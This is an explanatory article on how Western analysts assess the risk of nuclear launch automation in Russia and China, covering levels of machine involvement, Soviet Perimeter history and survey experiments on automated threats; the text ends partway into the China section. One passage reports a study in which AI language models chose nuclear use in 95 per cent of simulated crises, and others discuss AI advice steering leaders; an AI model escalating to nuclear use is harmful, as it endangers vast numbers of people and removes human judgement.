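# Why Western analysts disagree about Chinese and Russian nuclear automation risk

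## What do analysts mean by nuclear automation, and what do they disagree about?

Nuclear automation is the use of machines, working by fixed rules or with artificial intelligence (AI), for any task in the command of nuclear weapons, from sorting sensor data to triggering a launch. These tasks are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, computers and links that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. The American NC3 system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that it consists of 204 systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

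Russia and China disclose much less, so Western analysts have only fragments of evidence for judging how likely either government is to let a machine shape or take a launch decision. They reach very different conclusions, partly because they disagree about the two governments and partly because they use "automation", "AI" and "risk" to mean different things.

### From a warning to a launch

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite signalled that five intercontinental missiles had left a base in the United States. The alarm reached Serpukhov-15, an early-warning bunker near Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer. According to the journalist David Shipler (2022), Petrov's job was to judge whether the alarm was real and tell the officers above him, who would inform the General Staff, the central command of the armed forces. The General Staff would then report to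 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, who would decide whether to retaliate. After five minutes, Petrov concluded that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. He was right, as sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds had triggered the warning.

If he had reported an attack, the warning would have gone further up the chain of command. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a Russian system in which a "missile attack" signal goes from the early-warning command centre to the command posts of the air defence forces and the General Staff. The magazine Russian Life (2025) describes the next steps. The signal switches Kazbek, the computer system that connects leaders to the nuclear forces, from standby to combat mode. The president uses a portable terminal called Cheget, the "nuclear briefcase", to confer with the defence minister and the chief of the General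 Staff, who each have one. A preliminary command then brings the forces into coordination. If the president authorises a strike, the other two terminals must confirm it before the order goes to the launch crews. According to Leonid Ryabikhin, almost 6,000 officers are on duty at the combat posts of the land-based missile force.

All of this may have to happen within half an hour. Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). Some of that time goes to mechanical and administrative steps, and analysts cited in the *Defense Primer* (2024) estimate that an American president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Bruce Blair, an expert on US command quoted by the Congressional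 Research Service (2020), expected land-based missiles to fire two minutes after an order for an immediate response.

### Five levels of machine involvement

A machine can enter this path at any of five levels.

| Level | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Detects launches, tracks missiles, sorts images and signals | Judge what the data mean |
| Assessment | Combines the data and estimates whether an attack is under way | Accept or reject the estimate |
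| Recommended options | Proposes responses, with their pros and cons | Choose one, or refuse them all |
| Relaying an order | Carries an order that a leader has already given | Give the order; carry it out at the far end |
| Automated launch | Starts a nuclear strike when certain conditions hold | Nothing more, once someone has activated the system |

Sensing, assessment and recommended options are all decision support, meaning software that informs leaders and leaves the choice to them. This category is very wide, as Austin Long, a former Pentagon official now at MIT, shows in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). American presidents already have a decision aid, a binder of reference material known as the Black Book. Long imagines the same pages on a tablet, then in three-dimensional displays, then with links to databases.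 A later version might supply information that the president seems to be looking for but does not know how to request. The final version recommends courses of action, as a human adviser would. No single step looks outrageous, but Long thinks each one probably adds some risk.

The levels follow the path of the warning, but danger does not rise evenly along it. Relaying an order comes late, yet Long places it near the safe end because the leader has already decided and the software only has to find a working radio or landline route after an attack has cut others. He is much warier of software that redistributes missiles among targets during a strike, even though that also happens after the president's order. Analysts disagree more about early warning. American systems for processing infrared and radar data are already highly automated, and Long considers the extra danger of an AI false alarm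 modest. Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that there is no large dataset of nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated ones.

A system at any level of automation could in principle use either fixed rules or machine learning. A fixed-rule system follows if/then statements that people wrote, while a machine-learning system acquires its behaviour from data. Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson draw this distinction in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). They explain that a system that learns from data can behave in ways its designers did not anticipate, and that small, deliberate changes to its inputs can fool it. Fixed rules are easier to inspect, but they can still rely on a bad sensor, as in 1983.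 Automated launch does not need modern AI. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, remarks in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that a government could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago.

Analysts use "AI" loosely, which produces contradictions that are mostly about wording. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3. Earlier that year, participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop had agreed that AI was already in parts of NC3, mainly early warning and signals processing. But the workshop counted rule-based programs as "classic AI", and its main example of current American practice was the rule-based fusing of data from several command centres.

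Automated launch also differs from pre-delegation, in which leaders give lower-ranking people permission in advance to order a launch under stated conditions. A machine may alert those people that the conditions hold, and another may transmit their order, but a person still has to decide whether to launch. The two can be hard to tell apart. Long describes Perimeter, the Soviet backup command system often called Dead Hand, as "an algorithmic form of pre-delegation", while other writers class it as automated launch.

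### Four views

Most Western writing on the subject leans towards one of four positions. The labels are summaries, and an author may hold more than one position.

Sceptics think no government is likely to give launch decisions to a machine. Peter Singer's *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives two technical reasons. The system would have to withstand false inputs from an enemy, and there is no data from past nuclear wars to train it on. Singer also sees little military need. Conventional forces want AI to repeatedly find and hit moving targets, whereas nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually picked beforehand. But his main argument is political. He says leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not give up the most important decision of their lives. In China, only Xi Jinping can authorise a launch, as chairman of the Central Military Commission,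 the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces.

This argument is persuasive about a leader who is alive and in contact with his forces, but less so about what he would want to happen after an enemy has killed him. The conditional view starts from that second case. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2026) agree with Singer that most leaders are unlikely to automate launch, but they name three circumstances that could make it more likely. A state may fear a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill or cut off its leaders before they can order retaliation. It may expect AI to make conventional war so fast that it would lose before its leaders could respond. Or it may be losing a conventional war and want a nuclear threat that its enemy believes. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. Handing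 the decision to a computer could make the threat more believable by making it harder for the leader to back down, and Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiment in Britain found modest support for this effect.

Gordon Chang, who wrote *The Coming Collapse of China*, takes the high-risk view in the Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?*. He writes that Russia has already put nuclear weapons under autonomous control. He expects China to follow, chiefly because it refused in May 2024 to discuss American proposals for limits. Chang describes a similar motive to the one Schwartz and Horowitz describe, which is that it would make no sense for an enemy to kill China's leaders if their deaths set off an automatic strike. But he is more confident than they are that China will act on it. Schwartz and Horowitz say that some states might be tempted to automate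 in some conditions, while Chang treats Beijing's refusal to talk as a sign that it has more or less decided to.

On the indirect-influence view, the main danger is machine warnings and advice that steer human decisions. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Daryl Kimball (2026) worries about a leader with minutes to act choosing from strike options devised by algorithms. He also worries about automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer over their own judgement. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he calls keeping a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient. Shanahan extends the concern to intelligence and conventional systems outside NC3, whose outputs may reach a leader who does not know that AI shaped them. These dangers do not depend on a future decision to automate launch.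 Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission.

Some authors, such as Singer, belong partly to two camps. Much of his essay is about how AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that shorten the time to decide. Kimball could accept most of that, but they disagree about how leaders would treat a machine's advice. Singer does not believe that political leaders would blindly follow it against their own judgement, while Kimball thinks stress makes people do something close to that. Singer's point also depends on leaders knowing that the advice came from a machine, which Shanahan doubts.

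### Disputes that disappear once the level is named

Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, tells ChinaTalk that the slogan "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong". He wants AI throughout the system, above all in early warning. He and Kimball do not disagree about automated launch, though his position sounds opposed to Kimball's speeches. McGuire insists that a human must make the decision to use nuclear weapons first. Kimball proposes keeping AI in early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, which would still allow a great deal of AI in the sensors.

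Kimball and McGuire's remaining disagreement is narrower and concerns which decisions should be kept from AI. Kimball would bar it from selecting targets. McGuire firmly rules it out only for the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, and he expects that once weapons have been launched, AI will make many choices, possibly including whether to use more.

*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, an article from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI models if they can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can. But it rules out giving AI authority over courses of action or targets. Its author and Singer may differ about how useful AI's advice would be, but both oppose letting AI decide to launch.

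The level matters in the Petrov case too. Chang writes that procedure required Petrov to authorise a retaliatory launch, and that an AI system in his situation would almost certainly have launched. In Shipler's account, Petrov's job was assessment. If so, a machine in his position that made the mistake he avoided would have sent a false report to the General Staff and to Andropov, who would still have had to decide. That danger is serious, but it is the one Kimball describes, in which a leader under pressure receives a bad assessment. It lends little support to a forecast of automated launch.

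### Three meanings of "risk"

Analysts who agree on the level of automation they are discussing can still mean different things by "risk". They may mean the chance that a state builds a system, the chance that the system fails once built, or the harm a failure would cause. Schwartz and Horowitz treat these separately. They think most states are unlikely to adopt an automated launch system, but argue that such a system could malfunction or be hacked, with catastrophic results.

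Suppose one analyst gives a country a 50 per cent chance of building an automated launch system and thinks such a system would have a 0.1 per cent chance of launching in error over ten years. Another puts the chance of building it at 1 per cent and the chance of error over the same period at 5 per cent. Multiplying each pair of figures gives the same overall chance of an accidental launch, 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. Yet the first analyst will sound alarmed about that government's intentions and the second dismissive. Their estimates of the expected harm will also differ if one has in mind a single warhead and the other the whole arsenal.

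Much of the evidence in this debate bears on only one of the three. Singer cites a King's College London study in which AI language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. That result concerns how a model might behave if someone gave it the decision, not whether anyone will.

The chance that a state will adopt automated launch also depends partly on how likely the system is to fail. Horowitz observes that militaries want their systems to work, so leaders who see and believe proof that automated launch is unreliable are more likely to reject it. A government confident in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, has little reason to risk using an unreliable system, but one that lacks this confidence may decide that a machine that sometimes errs is better than no retaliation at all.

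### What remains in dispute

With levels and meanings fixed, the disagreement about Russia and China turns on five points:

- Whether Russian leaders' fear of a decapitation strike is strong enough to make automated retaliation attractive, or whether subordinates with authority in advance would serve them as well.
- Whether the Communist Party's control over China's nuclear weapons keeps machines away from the launch decision. Singer thinks so. The contrary argument is that rulers who distrust their officers may find a machine the safer delegate.
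- Whether short warning times push decisions towards machines, or whether faster detection would give leaders more time to think.
- Whether Russia and China have the technical capacity to automate these decisions reliably, and whether unreliability would stop them.
- Which sources deserve trust. Kimball collects official statements, Singer cites Chinese military procurement requests, and Chang relies heavily on messages from like-minded commentators.

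## Does Russia's fear of losing its leaders make automated retaliation likely?

Soviet leaders worried for decades that American missiles might kill them before they could order retaliation. Their engineers responded by building Perimeter, a backup command system that could still send a launch order after the leaders had been killed. Analysts who expect Russia to automate its nuclear forces rely heavily on this history, because it looks like an earlier case of the same fear leading Moscow to automate. Whether Perimeter is a precedent for automated retaliation depends on whether someone in a bunker still had to decide to launch, which witnesses dispute.

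### Why Soviet planners feared decapitation

During a command exercise in 1972, Soviet leaders heard a briefing on a hypothetical American attack that would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry. When someone asked Leonid Brezhnev to push a button, he "trembled" and asked whether this was definitely an exercise. A general who was there described the scene to interviewers for a Pentagon-funded study, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull's *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that virtually all the study's interviewees had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. This belief came partly from satellite photographs, in which American missile silos looked poorly protected and rather close together.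 Soviet commanders concluded that Washington meant to fire the missiles before anyone could hit them. They were partly right, as the American war plan did include a pre-emptive option.

An attacker who wants to avoid retaliation can target the missiles or the people who command them. Soviet planners thought they had a reasonable answer to the first danger, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces. In the second half of the 1960s, a high-level commission recommended a "deep second strike", which meant absorbing an attack and then firing whatever was left. Planners also considered launch on warning but rejected it. American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to disarm the Soviet Union, so Moscow could expect a good share of its own to survive. Podvig adds, however, that Soviet confidence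 depended on launch orders reaching the surviving missiles.

Soviet leaders were easier to hit than Soviet missile silos. The Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to spot incoming missiles early, and the warning satellites it later built would have added little time. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page about David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, dates the fear of decapitation to Brezhnev's time, when Soviet leaders realised that American missiles could kill them within minutes. The fear grew after the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983, but work on Perimeter was well under way by then.

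Viktor Surikov, who spent more than 30 years building and testing missiles and their control systems, told Hines in 1993 that the truly knowledgeable leaders did not believe Soviet forces could survive an attack and respond effectively, if at all. He said the basic Soviet posture was therefore to strike first. Podvig disagrees. He thinks Soviet forces existed to retaliate and were never under pressure to "use them or lose them". Burr and Savranskaya take a middle view, writing that pre-emption was never official doctrine but remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980.

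The two accounts do agree that communications were a weak point. A planner who shared Surikov's doubts could try to fire first, fire on warning, or make sure, as Perimeter was meant to, that an order would get through after the attack.

### How Perimeter worked

Most of what Westerners know about Perimeter comes from a few people. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, revealed it in a 1993 newspaper article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials had corroborated key details. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces, described the command system in a 2003 book, *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation*, which Podvig relies on for much of his account. Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* also covers the system in detail.

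Perimeter is inactive in peacetime. Podvig writes that in normal conditions the launch systems are physically incapable of carrying out an order. The leadership enables them by sending a preliminary command, which also authorises at least one reserve command post to order a launch by itself if certain conditions hold. Because the preliminary command is not a launch order, leaders might send it fairly readily in a crisis. Hoffman, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, calls this step the "permission sanction" and says that a "higher authority" would give it if it feared an attack.

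Blair also describes an activation step, in which the General Staff transmits a "fail deadly" message to a radio station outside Moscow. The message carries part of the codes that unlock the missiles. He adds that, contrary to public belief about presidential briefcases, the military holds all the codes it needs for a full-scale attack. Podvig insists that the preliminary command requires authorisation from the national leadership. If Blair is right, frightened generals could activate the system without the political leader, and a forecast based only on the leader's fears would miss that possibility.

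Once active, the system checks for nuclear explosions. Accounts of its instruments differ slightly. Surikov's design had seismic, light and radiation sensors, the summary by Burr and Savranskaya adds atmospheric density, and Hoffman mentions only seismic evidence. All the accounts describe sensors that detect explosions on Soviet soil rather than launches in America. This is an important safeguard, because sunlight on clouds caused a false satellite warning in 1983 but could not have set off a seismic sensor.

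The next condition is loss of contact. In Podvig's version, the reserve post must establish that both the leadership and the central command post of the General Staff are gone. Blair describes electronic devices that register a break in communications with the General Staff. This is a weaker test than the search for explosions, because a link can fail while everyone at the other end is alive. One stray detonation near Moscow might satisfy both conditions by setting off the sensors and cutting the cables. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have presumed that a single explosion was an accident and chosen not to retaliate, a judgment that sensors can't make.

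The duty crew might decide whether to retaliate, but accounts differ on how much control it has. Hoffman describes officers in hardened concrete globes deep underground who "could launch the command rockets" if they had permission in advance, seismic evidence of nuclear strikes and no communications. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly describe the system as automatically handing launch authority to a lower-level official. Blair gives the crew a much smaller role, in which a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest of the apparatus is "totally automated". Podvig says that nobody outside knows how much freedom the operators of the reserve post had.

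Few dispute the last step, in which the launch order goes out by radio to rockets that carry transmitters instead of warheads. According to Blair, a buried low-frequency antenna could reach these rockets up to 600 miles away. They would record the order, launch themselves and broadcast it while flying over the missile fields for about 30 minutes. American intelligence watched a test on 13 November 1984 but did not at first understand what it was. A communications rocket launched from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia relayed an order to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile, in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 launched 40 minutes after the first rocket and flew to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

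### Did a human have to decide?

Blair's test is good evidence that a missile could leave its silo without any action by its local crew. It is much weaker evidence that a machine could give the launch order, because the General Staff activated the system in the exercise. Podvig made this objection in 2006 in the comments under his article *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*. He accepted that individual missiles could launch without the crews at division or regiment level, but said this had little or nothing to do with an automatic response. In terms of the five levels, Blair showed that the Soviet Union had automated the relaying of an order, but automated launch would also require a machine to give the order.

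The article concerns a 1985 document that is probably the best single piece of evidence on the question. Its author, Oleg Belyakov, headed the Communist Party department that oversaw the arms industry. He complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top command would activate in a crisis, had not received enough attention. He was writing after the November 1984 test. If that test had demonstrated a fully automated system, Belyakov would very likely have known about it and would have had no reason to ask for one. He may have wanted something more ambitious than the existing system, but the word "fully" suggests that the existing system was partly automated, which fits a system with a crew.

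Surikov told a compatible story eight years later. He said that he and his subordinates had designed a trigger that would launch the command rockets based on sensor readings if the leadership was dead or out of contact. His institute's director and the party secretary for military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of Varfolomei Korobushin, a general he trusted, and it "was never realized". Surikov was describing his own project's failure, which makes him more believable than an engineer boasting of a success, but Hines wrote up the conversation from notes, not a recording.

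Other witnesses contradict him. In the summary by Burr and Savranskaya, Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich says that the Soviet Union explored automatic systems, found them "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. But Burr and Savranskaya also write that several other interviewees said the automatic trigger was deployed, for activation only during crises, and they cite the interviews with Korobushin, the party official Vitalii Kataev and Surikov. Surikov's interview does not support deployment of the trigger. Korobushin's case is more puzzling, since Hines notes that Korobushin first revealed the system to him. Korobushin may have been talking about the command rockets, which existed, and not the sensor trigger, or he and Surikov may have remembered things differently.

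Podvig's conclusion has become a little more guarded. In 2006 he said that Perimeter "did not and does not" have an automatic response. In 2025 he says the reserve post's autonomy is unknown, but maintains that Soviet documents show the system never operated in automatic mode. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. This reading seems the most likely, though it isn't settled. It fits the 1985 document and the accounts of Surikov, Danilevich and Hoffman, and conflicts only with Blair's strongest claims and the interviewees who said the trigger had been deployed.

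Loose wording makes the disagreement look wider than it is. A report by the think tank RAND on paths to accidental nuclear war describes Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership". That description also fits a system in which three officers in a bunker decide whether to launch, but a reader could easily take it to mean that no human is involved.

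### What is known of its condition today

Soviet forces introduced Perimeter in 1986, according to a Russian Defence Ministry web page cited in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019). Ryabikhin also reports that the commander of the missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on combat duty, but he says its capabilities are unknown. He repeats a claim that its central component runs on AI software but calls it unconfirmed, and the claim should carry very little weight in an assessment of Russia.

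The system may also have been in poor order at times. Blair wrote in 1993 that the Russians were lavishing resources on it, but in January 1997 the defence minister, Igor Rodionov, warned President Boris Yeltsin that the command systems for the nuclear forces, including the deep bunkers, were falling apart. "No one today can guarantee the reliability of our control systems," he wrote, in a letter quoted by the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. Russia has since spent heavily on repairs. Ryabikhin describes a new generation of the ordinary command system that can send orders straight to missile launchers and give the newer missiles their targets in flight. This further automates the relaying of orders and makes the crews in the field less necessary, but analysts can't infer from it who originates the order.

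Podvig thinks today's procedures may differ somewhat from the Soviet ones, but he expects the basics to be the same because the reasons behind them have not changed. Neither he nor Ryabikhin offers evidence that Russia has since adopted the automatic trigger that Akhromeev rejected.

### Does the past predict the future?

Analysts who see a high risk argue that Moscow built Perimeter, a machine to retaliate, because it feared a strike that would kill its leaders. If that fear returns, they expect Moscow to do the same again with better machines. Gordon Chang goes further and writes as though Moscow already has.

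Yarynich drew almost the opposite lesson. In interviews with Western journalists, including one for Wired in 2009, he presented Perimeter as a protection against haste. Without a backup, a leader who hears that missiles may be on their way can fire at once, perhaps on a false alarm, or wait and perhaps die with his missiles still in their silos. With Perimeter, he can activate the system and wait, because others will retaliate in his place if the attack is real. If the alarm is false, there are no explosions and nothing is launched. Had Perimeter been in service in September 1983, and had Petrov passed on the alarm, Andropov could have activated it and waited half an hour to see whether the five reported missiles arrived.

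Podvig's description of Soviet procedure supports this reading. After sending the preliminary command, the General Staff would wait for confirmation of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even in the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union began preparing to retaliate while an attack was still under way, it planned to wait for the first detonations. This preference for waiting went back to the 1960s and predated Perimeter, but Perimeter made waiting safer.

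The secrecy around Perimeter also suggests that any benefit it had was mostly in reassuring Soviet leaders. Belyakov's proposal would have had Moscow notify its enemy when it switched on the automatic system, because the system could not deter an enemy that didn't know about it. But the Soviet Union never tried to explain its command arrangements to Washington.

Yarynich's argument is a good reason to prefer Perimeter to launch on warning, but not a reason to keep a human in the bunker. A leader who wants to wait needs to be confident that retaliation will follow, and a computer could give him that confidence as well as a colonel could, or better. Danilevich gave a reason to keep the human when he said the Soviet military found the automatic version too dangerous and too unreliable.

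Perimeter also creates a risk of accidental launch, because once leaders have activated it, safety depends on sensors, radio links and a handful of people under terrible stress. Blair thought this risk was impossible to know but that it "clearly increases in a nuclear crisis", which is when leaders would turn the system on. They would accept that risk in exchange for less pressure to fire on a bad warning. That may well be a good trade, but it is hard to be sure without knowing how the crew would behave.

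As a precedent, Perimeter supports the sceptical and conditional views more than the high-risk view. In the mid-1980s the Soviet military intensely feared decapitation and had a design for an automatic trigger that party officials supported, but according to the best available account, the military rejected it. The United States also relied on people to deal with a similar problem. According to Blair, American commanders had authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. This pre-delegation had much the same conditions as Perimeter but used less machinery.

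Two cases are not many, and the Soviet refusal was a close call. One marshal overruled the designers on one general's advice, and another marshal might have decided differently. Better technology could also weaken the objection that automation is unreliable, or seem to weaken it to a leader who wanted it to. All of this is consistent with the conditional view, since fear did produce a serious proposal in the Soviet case.

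### What Russia fears now

The pressures Russia now faces affect different parts of its ability to retaliate, but analysts too often count each one as another argument for automation.

Long-range precision weapons come closest to the old fear of decapitation. Ryabikhin writes that Russian strategists worry about American superiority in such weapons, and that the military believes conventional strikes could undermine its nuclear forces and its ability to retaliate. Conventional Prompt Global Strike, an American programme for hitting distant targets quickly with conventional warheads, led Russian leaders to look for a response. If Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, as the witnesses describe, it would not respond to a conventional attack on the leadership. Moscow could loosen the conditions so that it did, but then a conventional bombing campaign combined with a communications failure might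 start a nuclear war. That risk would make keeping a crew much more attractive.

American missile defence could weaken Russia's ability to retaliate even if its leaders survive. The Golden Dome programme, which President Trump announced in 2025, worries Moscow because a shield that could not stop a full Russian attack might still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. Automation does little to solve this, because an interceptor works the same way whether a person or a machine ordered the launch. Russia needs either more missiles that survive a first strike or weapons that the shield cannot stop. Schwartz and Horowitz describe it developing the second kind: nuclear-powered cruise missiles, underwater drones and hypersonic gliders. Missile defence could still encourage Russia to launch on warning, before it has lost most of its force, but that is a separate risk from automated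 retaliation.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Both sides can now deploy more warheads, and there is no longer a legal basis for the inspections and data exchanges that Russia had already suspended in 2023. This probably makes worst-case planning more common in Moscow. It adds less to the fear of decapitation, because killing a country's leaders takes far fewer warheads than the treaty allowed.

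Attacks on warning radars are harder to assess. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. A government that has lost part of its warning network might become more anxious to fire quickly on whatever warning it still gets. Or it might decide that it can no longer trust its warnings and needs to be able to wait, which would make a backup like Perimeter more valuable. It would not need to remove the duty crew in either case.

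However, some of Russia's nuclear forces would survive an attack, because it keeps part of its arsenal on mobile launchers and submarines, which are much harder to destroy than silos. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers are assumed to survive an attack and still be able to destroy 80 targets in the United States. If half as many survived, a simple proportional estimate would still leave 40 targets destroyed, and it is hard to imagine that an American president would accept that loss if the loss of 80 was unacceptable.

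Mobile missiles alone do not solve the decapitation problem, because they still need a launch order. The solution is a backup system, which can include people. Suppose that in a surprise attack the leaders have a 50 per cent chance of getting an order out, and that a backup system, when needed, has an 80 per cent chance of working. The table shows the chance of retaliation if the leaders think the backup's crew is 90 per cent likely to launch when the conditions for launch are met, and if they think it is only 50 per cent likely. The numbers are invented.

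| Arrangement | Crew 90% likely to launch | Crew 50% likely to launch |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | 50% | 50% |
| Backup with a crew that decides | 86% | 70% |
| Backup with no human decision | 90% | 90% |

If Russia's leaders trust the crew, a crewed backup already provides almost all of the gain. Removing the crew raises the chance of retaliation by only four percentage points, from 86 to 90 per cent. If 80 targets are at stake, the attacker's expected loss rises by about three targets, which is unlikely to change its decision. Russia would also lose the only people who might notice that the sensors were wrong. If leaders doubt their officers, removing them raises the chance of retaliation by 20 percentage points, so leaders have a much stronger reason to do it. This is why the argument that rulers who distrust officers prefer machines is so important to this debate.

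Fear of decapitation makes it likely that Russia will keep and improve Perimeter. It makes automated launch likely only when combined with another factor, such as serious distrust of the crew or great faith in the software. Analysts who infer automated launch from the fear alone overlook the officer on the crew who could order the launch.

Some evidence suggests that Russia is moving toward launch on warning. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch as grounds for nuclear use, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks such statements may be meant to make an attacker less certain, and do not prove that Russia prefers launch on warning. If Russia did prefer it, Yarynich's safeguard would offer less protection than he hoped.

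### Would an automated threat pay?

A government might automate its weapons not only for defense but also to get its way in a crisis, by making its threats more believable. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) compare this to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

They tested this on British respondents with a story set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed the order, and in the second it has also confirmed that the system is on.

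Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment in three rounds. The first, in September 2023, included 800 members of the public, and the second, in February 2024, included about 1,060. Each of these participants read about only one of the two kinds of threat. For the second round, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, because it might have pushed people towards the expected answer. In the third round, in October 2024, 117 members of parliament (MPs) read the milder wording. Because so few MPs were available, each read about both kinds of threat, in random order.

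| Measure | Public | MPs |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Higher with automation, by 12.3 points in the first round | No significant difference; about 39% in both versions |
| Willingness to back down | Higher in the first round; not statistically significant in the second | Higher by about nine points |
| Belief that Russia might use nuclear weapons by mistake | Higher, by over 13 points in the first round | No significant difference |

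In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz report that public belief rose by over 13 points in a sample of more than 1,000. That sample size matches the second round's, so the two figures for belief need not conflict. They call the changes "meaningful but modest", which seems fair. In the first round, 20 per cent of the public strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. Support for crossing it was still between 42 and 47 per cent. Among the MPs, nine points is ten or eleven people.

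The result for MPs is odd because they were more willing to back down from an automated threat but found it no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have judged both threats equally likely to be carried out, but felt less sure of that judgment for the automated one and wanted to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought an unprecedented automated threat would be easier to use as an excuse to voters for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but they differ from the original theory, in which automation works by making the threat more credible. Showing each MP both versions side by side may also have drawn attention to the difference between them, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that defends this kind of design.

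The MPs' answers matter more than the public's for judging the incentive to automate, because politicians would be closer to the decision. Automating the threat had no effect on MPs' belief in it, which Schwartz and Horowitz say suggests the incentive is "somewhat limited". But two of their other results could make automation more tempting. The public did not become significantly more hostile to Russia or keener on military spending when the threat was automated, so the coercing state might face less backlash than expected. MPs also did not think automation made an accident more likely. If leaders elsewhere agree, one of their main reasons for caution is weaker than it should be.

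None of this is evidence about Russian plans. The respondents were British, and the experiment measured how the target of a threat might react, not whether a Russian leader would accept the loss of control or whether his generals would let him. The scenario also has little in common with Perimeter. In it, a machine launches first, in response to conventional missiles over Estonia, to protect a conquest. Perimeter, by every account, retaliates for a nuclear attack that has already destroyed the leadership, and a government could want that even if it thought the scenario's automated first strike was insane.

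Russia is still a reasonable choice for the scenario. It has made nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine, and Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the United States, China, Britain and France have all publicly committed to human control in some form, while Russia has not. Refusing to commit lets Russia keep the threat of automated retaliation available, and costs much less than building the system.

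A leader who took the experiment seriously might prefer to bluff. If the benefit comes from other people believing that the machine exists, he can announce one and keep the decision to retaliate for himself. Schwartz and Horowitz recognise this, and note that no state is likely to share its source code to prove its claim. They think even a modest probability that the system was real might make an enemy hesitate. The experiment did not test that, because respondents were told that Western intelligence had confirmed the claim. Such confirmation would be very hard to get in a real crisis, and NATO governments might make concessions because of a system that was not in use.

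## Does Communist Party control make automated launch in China less likely?

The Soviet Union dropped its automatic trigger because a marshal rejected it on a general's advice. In China that decision would belong to the Communist Party, and in practice to Xi Jinping. Sceptics think the Party would refuse more firmly than the Soviet military did, because it insists on controlling armed force itself. But that insistence could also favour automation, since a ruler who wants total control and doesn't trust his generals might prefer a machine that carries out his orders.

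### Who can order a Chinese nuclear launch

The Central Military Commission has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and Xi chairs it. The Party and the state formally have separate commissions, but the two normally have the same members. Singer claims that only Xi can authorise a launch, citing China's "chairman responsibility system", which gives the chairman the final say over the commission's work. It is less clear whether he would have to consult anyone first.

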